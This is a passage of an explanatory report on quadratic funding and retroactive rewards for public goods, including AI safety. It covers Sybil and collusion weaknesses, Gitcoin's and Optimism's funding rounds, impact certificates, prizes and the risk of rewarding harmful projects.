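Because the formula rewards having more donors, a donor with $100 could carry out a Sybil attack by opening a hundred accounts and giving $1 from each. With an unlimited matching pool, the project would receive $10,000 instead of $100.

A fixed pool limits the total loss, but the loss comes out of honest projects' shares. Suppose the lone donor in the table does this while donations to the other two projects stay the same. Total claims on the $5,000 pool rise from $10,200 to $20,100. The attacker's project now gets $2,463, the honest project with a hundred donors falls from $4,853 to $2,463, and the one with four donors falls from $147 to $75. An attacker who also owns the project gets the original $100 back too.

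Real people can do the same thing by agreement. Buterin and colleagues describe a cartel of a hundred members who each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds. If the pool covers a tenth of the full subsidy, the project gets $1.09 million and each member profits by $9,900. But a member who secretly gives nothing and still collects a share makes $10,692, so the cartel may fall apart. This incentive to cheat gives some protection against cartels of strangers, but much less against cartels of friends, who can watch and punish one another, and none against false accounts that all belong to one person.

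Smaller deals are harder to spot. Suppose two people each want to give $100 to their own project, and neither project has other donors. If they do this, neither project gets a subsidy. If each instead gives $50 to both projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)² = $200. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same trade in quadratic voting, where a project's score is the sum of the square roots of the votes people give it. Two voters who swap half their votes each increase their power by a factor of √2, even if neither can open a second account. From the outside, the swap looks like two people supporting each other's work, which it often may be.

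Buterin and colleagues want quadratic funding to help communities organise themselves, but they acknowledge that it works properly only if the donors don't already have close ties.

### Repairs and their costs

The obvious defence against false accounts is to check that each donor is a different person. Gitcoin's *quadratic funding* page acknowledges that the method depends on outside systems for this. These checks make giving less convenient and less private, and they can't stop real people from colluding.

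Another defence is to let people pay to reduce a project's funding. The square roots of opponents' payments then count as negative, so if a hundred supporters and twenty opponents each pay $1, the project gets (100 − 20)² = $6,400 instead of $10,000. This would let people act on a fear that a project is dangerous, which S-process recommenders can't do through their curves. It would also let a hostile group remove $3,600 from an unpopular but harmless project for $20.

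Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* instead reduces the match for any two people who put a lot of money into the same projects. It multiplies each pair's subsidy by

*M*/(*M* + *T*ᵢⱼ)

where *T*ᵢⱼ is the sum of √(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) over all the projects in the round, and *M* is a number the sponsor chooses. If *M* is $10 and two people each give $1,000 to one project, they attract about $20 instead of $2,000. However much they give, they can never attract more than 2*M*.

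This works well against a few people with a lot of money, but badly against many small accounts. A group of *k* colluders can still take up to *k*(*k* − 1)*M*, which for a hundred accounts and an *M* of $10 is $99,000. If each account gives $1, the discount only cuts their subsidy from $9,900 to $9,000. The sponsor could cut it to $900 by setting *M* at 10 cents, but a project with a hundred honest donors giving $1 each would lose just as much. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) reports that pairwise discounting fails its technical definition of collusion resistance.

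The method also penalises people who share a strong preference, as a commenter on Buterin's proposal objected. Buterin agreed, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe a further repair, connection-oriented quadratic funding, which matches agreement between groups rather than between individuals. For each pair of groups, the software adds up the gifts from people who belong only to the first group, then does the same for the second. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. If all of a project's $100 comes from one group, the project gets no subsidy. If two groups with no members in common give $50 each, it gets $100 before the sponsor scales the amounts to fit the pool.

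Someone has to define the groups, and Gitcoin, which knew little about its donors' social ties, treated everyone who gave to a particular project as a group. Donors to several projects belong to several groups, and each membership counts in proportion to how they divide their money. As a result, a person who gives to only one project adds nothing to that project's match. The project's group includes all its donors, which leaves no outsiders to agree with them, so the match has to come from the other groups those donors belong to.

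A hundred accounts that support a single project therefore gain nothing, whether they are fake or belong to honest newcomers. An attacker can make fake accounts look different from one another by also giving to other projects, but this costs money and reduces each account's weight. One volunteer who had managed Gitcoin rounds complained that the method penalises donors who independently judge the same projects to be good. Four of the eight managers interviewed worried that people now had less reason to take part.

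An earlier version had a stronger guarantee that if a whole group increased its gifts, the subsidy could grow no faster than the square root of the increase. But real donors had so many groups in common that the software discounted almost every gift, and the projects received very similar amounts. Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee so that the amounts would again differ clearly between projects.

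The simulations had 25 donors in five groups, one project and a potentially unlimited matching pool. The replacement did better than both ordinary quadratic funding and unmatched giving when donors cared about one another, even when the groups didn't reflect who cared about whom. But the simulations didn't include false accounts or competition for a fixed pool, which are two of the main reasons to want a replacement.

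### People who don't donate

The proof counts benefits only to the people in its model, all of whom can donate. Suppose a project benefits a thousand people equally, but only a hundred of them can donate. The donors stop giving when another dollar of funding would be worth a total of $1 to them. That dollar would be worth a total of $10 to all thousand people, so the project is still underfunded.

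Some of the missing people have never heard of the project or have no money to spare. Others, such as future generations, can't give at all, and they may have the most to gain from work that prevents a catastrophe. When projects compete for a fixed pool, those that mainly help people who can't give will tend to get less money than those that help today's donors.

Donors can give on behalf of future people, but that brings back the problem of overcounting. If ten donors each value a future person's benefit as highly as their own, the formula counts that benefit ten times. Funding then depends on how many donors care about future people rather than on how many future people would benefit.

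The proof measures benefits by what people would pay, and a rich person can pay more than a poor one for the same benefit. Buterin and colleagues set this aside by assuming that society has already distributed basic resources fairly.

### Preferences are not knowledge

The formula takes *V*ᵢ, the value each person places on a project, as given. If a thousand people wrongly think a useless safety project will protect them, they will give to it, and the sponsor will multiply their donations. Buterin admits that it seems impossible to distinguish a project that really benefits a number of people from one that has tricked the same number into believing it does. Someone who gives a dollar also has little reason to spend an hour checking the project first.

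Replacing the public with experts doesn't solve this. Experts who advise a foundation are usually trying to predict what will help other people, not buying something for themselves with their own money, and the proof doesn't show how to combine predictions. If ten experts each give a project the same sum, it gets a hundred times what it would get if only one of them gave that sum. Freitas accepts that a funder should be more confident when experts agree, but sees no reason to increase the money by exactly that factor. The increase should depend, for example, on whether the ten studied the project separately or all copied one colleague.

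Some theorists want quadratic funding to also reward people for being right. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for letting groups of people govern AI agents, combines ideas from quadratic funding with pledges that take effect only if they reach a target, and with payments for reporting beliefs. Buterin has suggested refunding part of donors' money some years later, depending on how many people then think the project was a good idea. This would give donors a reason to investigate before giving, but they would be betting on later opinion, which could also be wrong.

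## What happened when quadratic funding was tried?

Gitcoin's quadratic funding rounds attracted tens of thousands of donors, but also thousands of fake accounts, and a few projects received much of the matching money. In 2025 Gitcoin made quadratic funding one of several methods it used, and in 2026 it began to close its grants programme. Other organisations have run few well-known rounds in areas close to AI safety.

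### Gitcoin's rounds

| Round | Year | Donor accounts | Donations | Matching pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 200 | $13,000 | $25,000 |
| 6 | 2020 | 1,526 | $228,000 | $175,000 |
| 9 | 2021 | over 12,000 | $1.3M | $500,000 |
| 12 | 2021 | 28,416 | $5.0M | about $1M (main round) |

The figures for round 1 and the last pool come from *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history by Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, who wrote it with help from the AI model Claude and asked colleagues to correct it. The other figures come from Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Gitcoin's brief on round 9 and Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (2021). Owocki writes in *where does legitimacy come from?* (2026) that Gitcoin has directed $69 million to about 4,000 projects since it began.

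In round 12, the typical gift was about $2 and the median donor made ten gifts, so a typical donor gave about $20. Donors gave $175 on average, so most of the money must have come from a minority who gave much more.

Sponsors supplied far less than the theory requires. In round 9 they added less than 40 cents for each dollar donated, while the earlier example of a hundred equal gifts required $99. The Ethereum Foundation paid for most of the early matching, and dozens of crypto companies joined from round 7. In 2021 Gitcoin listed six reasons why sponsors gave, only one of which was charity.

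A small share of projects attracted most of the matching funds. In round 12, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5% of the main pool, or $25,000. Ten of the 758 projects reached the cap, which moved roughly $414,000 from them to the others. Without the cap, those ten would have received about $664,000, more than half of the pool.

The pattern was similar in October 2025, when the donation platform Giveth ran a round with Gitcoin for developer tools. Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) lists ten projects that reached a cap of $10,000 each. Those ten received half of the $200,000 pool, and the other 38 received an average of about $2,600.

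### False accounts and collusion

Gitcoin estimated how many accounts were fake by paying people to judge random samples. It then combined their judgments with fixed rules and a machine-learning model to flag suspicious accounts, and ignored them when calculating the match. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives results for four rounds in 2021 and 2022.

| Round | Estimated share of false accounts | Share of accounts flagged |
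|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | about 12% |
| 14 | 22.1% | 35.8% |

The estimates are rough. For round 12, Bernardineli gives 26.3% instead of 16.4% if the calculation includes accounts that Gitcoin had barred from matching.

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts, although it estimated that only about 9,900 were false. If that estimate is right, at least 6,000 real donors, more than a third of those flagged, lost their influence over the match. Gitcoin had cut the number of human checks from 12,000 to 3,000, which saved about $14,000 but made the software less reliable. It calculated that the flags protected $879,000 of matching money from fraud, but part of that sum was probably money that real donors had tried to direct.

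Many of the people behind the false accounts wanted airdrops, the free tokens that crypto projects sometimes give early supporters, rather than matching money. They donated from several accounts in the hope of collecting several shares, which distorted the match just as much as a deliberate attack. A safety charity has no tokens to hand out, so it should attract fewer of these donors, though an applicant could still open false accounts to win more matching.

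Gitcoin at first preferred to give unverified donors' gifts less weight rather than exclude them. Donors who linked more proofs of identity could raise the weight of their gifts from 50% to 150%. Gitcoin argued that if it required full verification, perhaps only 20 people in a community of 100 would bother, and those 20 would have all the power.

By 2025 the rules were stricter. Giveth matched only gifts above $1 from donors with a high enough score on Human Passport, an identity-checking service. It also used the connection-oriented formula, which gives less weight to donors with similar giving patterns. Staff then looked for false accounts that had passed the checks and found that removing them made no practical difference to the results.

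These defences hurt a project called Recon. It ranked 5th of 48 by the amount it raised and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by matching money. Only nine of its gifts, worth about $150, qualified for matching, and four of those came from people who had supported no other project. Giveth did not accuse Recon of cheating. Its founders had spent a lot of time promoting the round to people whose gifts attracted very little matching money.

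Organisers mostly preferred the new formula when they had a choice. Miller and colleagues report that 32 of the 38 rounds on Gitcoin since late 2023 used it, alone or blended with the old one, and paid out about $4 million. All eight round managers they interviewed thought it divided money better. The study did not compare rates of fraud before and after the change, so this is evidence of what organisers liked rather than of whether the new formula reduced fraud.

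Collusion is harder to measure because the accounts involved may all belong to real people, and Gitcoin's brief gives no rate for it. Pasquini shows why regular rounds make it easier for two project leaders to trade donations. In a single round, either can accept the other's gift and give nothing back. If they expect another round, both have a reason to keep their word, because the one who is cheated can end the arrangement.

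Gitcoin also had milder deals. In round 14, one project gave out digital badges, and people then noticed a jump in its donations. Another project offered a special role in its chat group. Staff asked for a clearer rule on what counted as buying support.

AI agents should make false accounts cheaper to run, because an agent could give each account its own history and a different pattern of gifts. That would weaken a formula that detects donors who behave alike. But the published results of the 2025 and 2026 rounds don't separate accounts run by agents from other false accounts, so we can't tell from them whether agents have made fraud harder to stop.

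Cheating a quadratic rule can be cheap even without AI if nobody checks identities. Token holders vote on the rules of the crypto exchange Uniswap. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates that if Uniswap used quadratic voting without identity checks, an attacker could match the voting power of all the honest voters with about $75,000 spread over many accounts. With one vote per token, the attacker would need about $300 million.

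### Why Gitcoin changed course

Gitcoin first combined quadratic funding with retroactive rewards in early 2025, in a $1.4 million round, according to its own history. Later that year it closed Grants Lab, the unit that made its grants software, because it saw no clear path to profit, as The Defiant's *Gitcoin to Shut Down Grants Lab* (2025) reports.

The autumn round divided roughly $1.8 million among six fields. Giveth's two quadratic rounds accounted for $300,000 of this. Gitcoin chose direct grants and a system of peer-reviewed certificates, rather than quadratic funding, for academic and applied research.

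In early 2026 Gitcoin's chief of staff proposed ending the grants programme in its existing form and replacing it with a year-long d/acc programme of three to five campaigns on specific problems (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*). Gitcoin would select the entrants, pay them as they reached milestones and require them to report results. An internal committee or a council of experts might make the selections. This is much closer to how a foundation works than to a crowd directing a matching pool.

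The chief of staff's *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (2026) confirmed that Gitcoin was closing the old programme and would launch the new one in the second quarter. It also announced a shift in focus to people whose livelihoods AI threatens, and by July Gitcoin (2026) was planning a local platform to help laid-off professionals find work. Gitcoin does not appear to have published results for any d/acc campaign. By one forum member's reading, the example plan contained only about $150,000 for matching, compared with more than $1 million for running costs.

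Quadratic funding is therefore no longer Gitcoin's main method. The formula's faults may have contributed, but a shortage of money seems to have mattered more. Owocki writes that Gitcoin's market "almost completely evaporated" between 2024 and 2026. Gitcoin's matching fund, almost entirely in crypto, shrank from just under $24 million in December 2024 to $10.2 million in July 2026.

Gitcoin (2025) also regretted giving money away rather than investing it. It calculated that it could have made 100 to 300 times its money by buying stakes in the standout projects from earlier rounds. That estimate relies on picking the winners in hindsight, but it helps explain why the new proposal included convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

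### Trials closer to AI safety

In 2024 Manifund ran EA Community Choice, a $200,000 round for projects in the effective altruism movement. An anonymous member of the movement supplied the money. Manifund gave participants money to donate, with bonuses for people who had contributed to the movement, and matched donations using quadratic funding. It wanted a wide range of people to feel involved, and cited both the theory and Gitcoin's experience in choosing the formula.

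Participants were not spending their own money, so when they gave to a weak project they gave up only the chance to support a better one. This made the round more like a vote than the market in the original proof, where each gift shows how much the donor values the project.

Manifund's list of payments from the round's account includes $2,566 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, $1,672 for a Christian group and $918 for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Projects on catastrophic risk received less. An introductory biosecurity syllabus got $197, a project to test messages about AI risk got $96, and an AI safety reading group got $64. These sums are too small to support a researcher for long, though a larger funder might use them to see which projects people liked.

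Manifund does not appear to have published its own conclusions. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, one participant describes spending a couple of evenings with a partner deciding how to give away $600. They took notes on most of the projects and thought the round revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community. They took more care than critics expect of small donors, but people who publish their notes are probably not typical.

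A larger round in April and May 2026 paid for work to protect Ethereum users from theft and software flaws. TheDAO Security Fund supplied 500 ETH, which Giveth (2026) valued at about $1 million, and other sponsors raised the pool to 637 ETH. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that organisers accepted 134 of more than 250 applications. The round's 3,934 donors gave over $315,000, and about half of the eligible donors gave $20 or less. EtherWorld was a media partner of the round, which is a reason to trust its praise less than its figures.

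The organisers gave verified security experts four times the usual weight in the match. Of the 200 experts, 172 took part. They made up 4% of donors, but if everybody had given equal amounts and the weight applied directly to each gift, they would have counted for about 15% of the weighted total. Giving experts extra weight partly answers the objection that a crowd may not know which work is useful. However, somebody must first decide who is an expert, which is part of the job that quadratic funding was meant to avoid.

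SEAL 911, an emergency response service, received the most, with 31.2 ETH, just under the cap. The Red Guild, which does security education and research, received 27.8 ETH, and the independent investigator ZachXBT received 25.4 ETH. Four of the top ten projects had SEAL in their names. These amounts reflect what donors wanted to support, but they don't measure how much theft the projects prevented. After the round, Giveth said it was preparing a full retrospective.

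Gitcoin's sponsors also paid for rounds on causes such as climate and longevity in 2022. No well-known quadratic round has focused on AI safety or biosecurity.

### Does an audience win the money?

Six of the eight managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed said that the ordinary formula favoured the most popular projects. One said donors pick projects they know or have a connection to, instead of looking through the list for the best. Another pointed out that donors lack time to read every description, so a project does well if many people can remember its name. Some applicants may therefore find it easier to raise money through marketing than by doing better work.

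Giveth's 2025 results suggest that the new formula weakens this effect. In the round for data and technical standards, which had a $100,000 pool, none of the top five projects reached the cap. The Hypercerts Foundation received $10,312 with 23 donors, while Superchain Eco received $10,047 with 82. In the developer-tools round, a project with 29 donors and another with about 600 both received $10,000, but the cap may have hidden a difference between them.

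Many winners still had an audience because they made things that donors already used. Revoke.cash helps people cancel permissions that let an app spend their tokens, and Blockscout lets them look up transactions. Both reached the cap in 2025, and both were in the top ten of the 2026 security round. This popularity is informative because somebody who uses a tool every week knows whether it works, but donors can't judge a theorist with no users in this way.

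One round manager argued from experience that heavily promoted projects can win support once or twice, but lose it if donors don't see progress. This check is plausible for software that changes every few months. It would work much less well for research that takes years, because donors would have little except a project's publicity to judge it by between rounds.

Defenders also say that a crowd finds small projects that committees miss. *Dispatches from the Quadratic Lands* points out that Uniswap and another exchange, 1inch, received early support through Gitcoin before they became central to crypto finance. But a few successes among about 4,000 projects don't show that the crowd chose well, or that a committee would have rejected these two. No published account of Gitcoin's rounds includes a fair comparison, which would give the same applications to a committee and a crowd, then follow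 the projects on which they disagreed.

Small projects got more money in some rounds, but partly because organisers adjusted the formula's results. The cap in round 12 increased the match for projects below it by about 70%, according to Gitcoin's rough figures. In the 2026 security round, organisers guaranteed every accepted project at least a third of an ETH (about $700) and took the money from the more successful projects.

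## How are retroactive rewards meant to work?

Recommenders in an S-process and donors in a quadratic round have to guess which projects will turn out well. A retroactive funder waits for results, so someone else has to make that guess and cover the project's costs until the reward arrives.

### From certificates of impact to Optimism

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "certificates of impact". Anyone who does something good would issue a certificate for it, which they could keep, share or sell. A philanthropist who buys the certificate should treat owning it as equal to having done the good deed themselves, and so should pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the deed happen. For example, the developers of a malaria vaccine could give part of their certificate to early backers, much as a start-up gives shares to investors, and a foundation that cares about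 malaria could later buy the whole certificate from the developers and backers.

Paying for a finished vaccine does good only if it leads other people to expect similar payments and start new work. Each foundation therefore has a reason to let somebody else reward the last success while it spends its own money on the next project.

The idea gained a sponsor in 2021, when Optimism promised to spend its profits from handling transactions on experiments in funding public goods. Buterin set out the design in *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (2021), on the premise that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. A body called the Results Oracle would decide on the rewards, and Buterin suggested starting with 20 to 50 skilled, long-term contributors to the network. Optimism hoped to give free software an equivalent of the "exit", when a start-up's founders and investors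 sell their shares. In its first trial, in late 2021, it paid $1 million to 58 of 76 nominated projects, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*.

Buterin's premise is clearly right about some things. In *Impact Markets* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the examples of penicillin, which obviously worked, and flying cars, which obviously didn't. But he also asks how anyone would count the lives saved by lobbying that prevented a pandemic. Waiting to judge a project helps only if its value becomes clearer with time, and the value of work that prevents rare catastrophes may not.

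### Who pays before the reward

Investors could cover the early costs at a profit if they pick projects better than the foundation does. Suppose a malaria project costs $1 million, and a foundation's picks succeed one time in four. The foundation then spends $4 million per success. If an investor's picks succeed half the time, the investor spends $2 million per success. The foundation can then offer $3 million for each success, which saves it $1 million and earns the investor $1 million.

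This gain comes entirely from the investor's better judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants use a similar idea on a small scale, though speculators who choose well earn only a larger budget to give away.

Some investors would profit without contributing any judgment. If everyone can see that a $1 million project will do $5 million worth of good, the first person to buy the certificate at cost can resell it for almost $5 million. An auction would pass that profit to the project's founders, but the foundation would still pay about $5 million for something it could have had for $1 million. Alexander mentions an AI safety researcher who earns a six-figure salary but whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year. With a successful market, foundations could end up paying many times more for the same work.

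Alexander suggests making investors compete to accept the smallest share. If the winner pays $1 million for 21% of the certificate, they receive $1.05 million at a $5 million valuation. The founders keep the other 79% as credit that they can't sell, so the foundation doesn't have to pay for it. Alexander calls this a bit of a hack.

A large project also needs several investors, who may each hold back until the others commit. Alexander proposes conditional pledges, like those Buterin and colleagues suggested for quadratic funding. American law is another obstacle. A lawyer told Alexander that certificates would count as unregistered securities, which projects could probably sell only to people who earn more than about $200,000 a year.

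### What a hypercert records

Buyers need to know what they are buying, and that nobody has already sold it to someone else. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023) designed the hypercert, a standard digital certificate, for this purpose. It records who did the work, what they did and when. It also defines which effects of the work it covers, over what period, and what rights the owner has.

A hypercert is designed to record what work was done and leave out how much good it did. For example, it might record that someone protected 200 trees in 2022. That person might estimate that the trees removed five tons of carbon dioxide from the air, while an independent auditor who finds some of them unhealthy might estimate four. Both estimates stay on the public record, and buyers decide which to believe.

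Owners can sell a fraction of a hypercert or divide it by year or type of work. They can also "retire" it by sending it to an address from which nobody can move it, which proves that they don't intend to resell it. No two hypercerts should cover the same work, but anyone can create one, and the same software project might appear on two blockchains under different names. The foundation's tools can help people spot these overlaps but can't prevent them.

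### When is a project worth backing?

An investor who cares only about money should back a project that costs *C* if

*p*·*q*·*R*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the work succeeds, *q* is the chance that someone really pays for a success, *R* is the reward, *r* is the yearly return the investor requires, and *t* is the number of years until payment. The reward therefore has to be larger than *C*(1 + *r*)ᵗ/(*pq*). If the founders keep half of the reward for themselves, it has to be twice that.

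The table applies this to two invented projects that each cost $100,000, for an investor who wants 10% a year.

| | Speculative research | Defensive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that someone pays for a success | 50% | 80% |
| Years until payment | 5 | 1 |
| Average cost per success | $2.0M | $200,000 |
| After adding the return for waiting | $3.2M | $220,000 |
| After allowing for doubt about payment | $6.4M | $275,000 |

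The research needs a reward 64 times its cost, while the tool needs less than three times. Much of that difference comes from the research's low chance of success, which would also make direct grants for this kind of research expensive, at $2 million per success. Waiting to pay costs the foundation nothing if it can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime. But if investors think there is only an even chance of being paid, the foundation has to offer $6.4 million for work they would otherwise have backed for $3.2 million, even if it fully intends to pay.

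Many investors would refuse to fund the research even at that price. Someone who put $4 million into forty such projects would have a 36% chance of getting nothing back. If all forty depended on one foundation that would reward either every success or none, the chance would be 56%. Spreading money across projects reduces the risk that all of them fail, but not the risk that the foundation changes its mind about paying rewards.

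Alexander describes several ways this could happen. If a foundation sets aside $1 million for rewards and investors put $10 million into projects, the investors get back ten cents per dollar on average, however good the projects are. A foundation could instead promise to reward everything that meets its standard, but a new chief executive might then raise the standard or lose interest in a cause such as malaria. Having many independent buyers would help most, but a new market won't have them.

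Even a buyer who wants the product may pay too little for it. Once a company has developed a vaccine, it can't take back what it spent, so the buyer can push for a price that covers little more than the cost of making each dose. Companies that expect this won't develop the vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Buterin's design limits bargaining after the Results Oracle decides what a project is worth. If the Oracle values a project with 10,000 tokens at $1 million, it offers to buy any of the tokens for $100 each. It can raise the offer later if the project proves more useful than it first seemed. But investors have to commit their money long before they see an offer, so they have to guess what the Oracle will decide.

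### Prizes and purchase commitments

Funders can reduce this doubt by promising a reward before the work begins. Devpolicy's *Enhancing value of development prizes* (2018) distinguishes challenges, which invite solutions to a specific problem, from awards that recognise proven achievements. Contestants in a challenge know the target in advance, and usually the sum, though a rival may still win. Retroactive funding resembles a recognition award, except that it is meant to pay enough, and regularly enough, for people to plan around it.

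An advance market commitment promises a fixed subsidy for each unit that buyers choose to purchase, until the fund runs out. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) explains it as a solution to the hold-up problem, because the donor commits to the subsidy before the company invests. The company still has to make a vaccine that buyers want to earn the subsidy.

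Donors tried this with a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. All three economists had helped to design the scheme. The estimate counts the benefits of the vaccines, so we can't tell from it how many of those lives donors could have saved by buying vaccines in the usual way.

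To make such a promise, a donor has to specify in advance what it wants. It can do that for a vaccine against a known disease, but not for an unknown theorem in agent foundations. A retroactive funder can reward a discovery that nobody thought to ask for, but investors then have less idea what will earn a reward.

Alexander suggests a compromise in which the funder publishes a rough scale, such as $500,000 for an AI alignment insight as important as certain past insights it names, and $100,000 for a minor one. Even the larger reward wouldn't attract investors to research that would probably fail. Assuming the five-year wait and even odds of payment in the table, they would fund $100,000 of research for a $500,000 reward only if the research had at least a 64% chance of success.

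### Projects that could do harm

So far, we have assumed that a project can do no worse than fail. Suppose instead that a project has an even chance of doing $10 million worth of good or $30 million worth of harm. On average, it does $10 million worth of harm. But if the reward equals the good it does and can't fall below zero, its expected reward is $5 million. An investor who doesn't care about the harm would invest $1 million in it.

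In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) made this objection central to a debate about whether anyone should launch such markets. They worried most about work on catastrophic risks, where a project could publish dangerous information, run a hazardous machine learning or virology experiment, or intensify competition between AI companies.

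Ordinary grants have a milder version of the problem, since one mistaken funder can pay for a dangerous project. With retroactive rewards, such a project can attract money without anyone being mistaken, because every investor could agree that it is harmful on average and still want to own its certificate.

One participant in the debate pointed out that sceptics can't correct the price by betting against the certificate. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well and earning $1 million, its certificate is worth $100,000 on average. Anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average, however much damage the project does in the other 90% of cases.

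A team running a small impact market replied that prize contests have the same flaw and don't seem to routinely cause catastrophes. The team could also remove any certificate from its website. These are good reasons not to worry much about its own contest, which rewarded forum posts, but they are less reassuring about a market offering millions of dollars for AI or virology research.

### Proposed remedies

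The main proposal is to pay a project according to its expected value at the start or the value of its result, whichever is lower. The project in the example began with an expected value of −$10 million, so it would earn nothing even if it turned out well.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would keep to this rule. People who know that a gamble succeeded tend to think it was safer than it was. Some funders will prefer to buy whatever they like. Because a certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer, careful funders can't cancel out a careless one. If the project in the example costs $1 million, an investor who doesn't discount for the wait needs only a one-in-five chance that someone will later pay the full $10 million for a good outcome to break even.

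Taken literally, the rule would also exclude some good long shots. Research with a 5% chance of doing $100 million worth of good has an expected value of $5 million, so a funder would pay at most $5 million for a success, but the investor in the table needs $6.4 million. Funders could avoid this by using the original expected value only to screen out harmful projects and paying in full for the others. They would still have to work out what a project might have done, which retroactive funding was supposed to spare them. Alexander thinks spotting possible harm is at least somewhat easier than predicting success.

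Another suggestion is to make participants pay a deposit, which they lose if the project does harm. To deter the investor in the example, the deposit on a $1 million project would have to be more than $8 million. Few researchers could afford that, and no deposit could match the damage from a catastrophe. Someone would also have to estimate the danger in advance to set the amount.

Insurers could take over that job if every project had to buy cover for any harm it caused. A fair premium for the example project would be $15 million, three times the expected reward, so nobody would start it. But an insurer couldn't pay for a global catastrophe, and has no past cases to base a price on. People would also have to buy the insurance before they began, when many wouldn't yet have thought of selling a certificate.

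A marketplace could also refuse to list dangerous projects. That requires managers who can recognise and remove them, which is why Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially concerned about decentralised markets that nobody can shut down. The Hypercerts Foundation goes further and advises against retroactive funding wherever significant harm is possible, although it names AI safety as a field that hypercerts could serve.

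Ofer and Cotton-Barratt noticed the same problem with creating impact markets. Someone who founded one might hope to sell the credit for a large sum if it succeeded, but wouldn't have to pay for the damage if it went badly. They therefore asked funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance.

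## What have retroactive rewards, prizes and impact markets paid for?

Optimism has run the largest trial of retroactive funding. Between 2021 and 2025 it rewarded hundreds of projects, mostly software, and it changed how it judged them in almost every round. Impact markets have moved far less money. Prizes for AI safety research have mostly paid for essays, experiments and tests that took weeks or months.

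### Voting on projects

| Round | Year | Rewards | Projects paid | Voters | What decided a project's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | $1M | 58 | 22 | Sum of the square roots of its votes |
| 2 | 2023 | 10M OP | 195 | 69 | Mean vote |
| 3 | 2023–24 | 30M OP | 501 | 145 | Median vote, if at least 17 people voted for it |
| 4 | 2024 | 10M OP | 230 | 108 | Its scores on measures that voters chose |
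| 5 | 2024 | 8M OP | 79 | 111 | Median vote within its category |

From the second round on, Optimism paid in OP, its own token. The third round's 30 million OP was worth about $90 million, according to Gitcoin. The voters, called badgeholders, had a reputation in the field, and each had equal voting power.

Optimism's first retroactive funding round used the quadratic funding formula without the final squaring, so the top project got only three times as much as the 25th. With the squaring, which Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) suggested adding, it would have got nine times as much. Buterin also thought the winners were somewhat better than the top projects in a comparable Gitcoin round, but couldn't tell whether this was because 22 skilled voters chose better than a crowd or because projects are easier to judge in hindsight than in advance.

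Hindsight didn't help voters judge projects they knew nothing about. Almost none of them could tell whether ethereum.cn, a site that translates technical articles into Chinese, was excellent or hardly used. Optimism could have added voters from China, India and Latin America, but then only a few people on a large panel would have understood any one project.

In the second round, each of the 69 voters in effect controlled about 145,000 OP, so a project that got 1% of one person's vote received about 1,450 OP. All 195 projects got something. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) acknowledges that many recipients were surprised. This was a bad sign, because rewards can't encourage new work if nobody expects them.

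Optimism then replaced the mean with the median, because one voter who gives a very large amount to a friend's project can raise its mean a lot but hardly moves its median. The software ignored people who didn't vote on a project, but it counted small votes and votes of zero, and either could lower the median sharply. Suppose eight voters give a project 10,000 OP each and nine give it 50,000 each, so the median is 50,000. If one more person votes to give it 10,000, or nothing, the median falls to 30,000.

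In *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) show that voters could gain by misstating their views under every rule Optimism used in its first four rounds. They recommend a rule under which voters can't gain by lying if they want the final division of money to be as close as possible to the one they prefer. But if a tenth of the voters gave everything to one project, the rule wouldn't guarantee that project a tenth of the money.

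The larger problem in the third round was the workload. Voters faced 643 applicants, and the median voter spent 16 hours on the round, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024). *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* reports that the average voter judged more than 200 projects. A voter who judged that many in 16 hours had less than five minutes for each. Applicants who feared missing the 17-vote minimum privately messaged voters to ask for support, and some voters complained that the round had become a popularity contest.

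The rewards also did little to pick out exceptional work. A project in the top 1% got about six times as much as the median. The biggest winner, Protocol Guild, received 660,000 OP for more than 100 full-time contributors, or about 6,000 OP each, while 112 people who applied as individuals averaged about 15,000 OP.

### From projects to measures

In the fourth round, Optimism asked voters to choose from 16 measures of success, such as the number of transactions or the fees users paid, instead of voting on individual projects. It limited the round to applications running on its own and related networks, where anyone can count how much an application is used. Software calculated the reward that each voter's choices implied for every project, then took the median across voters. Optimism capped each reward at 500,000 OP, redistributed the excess and dropped any project due less than 1,000 OP.

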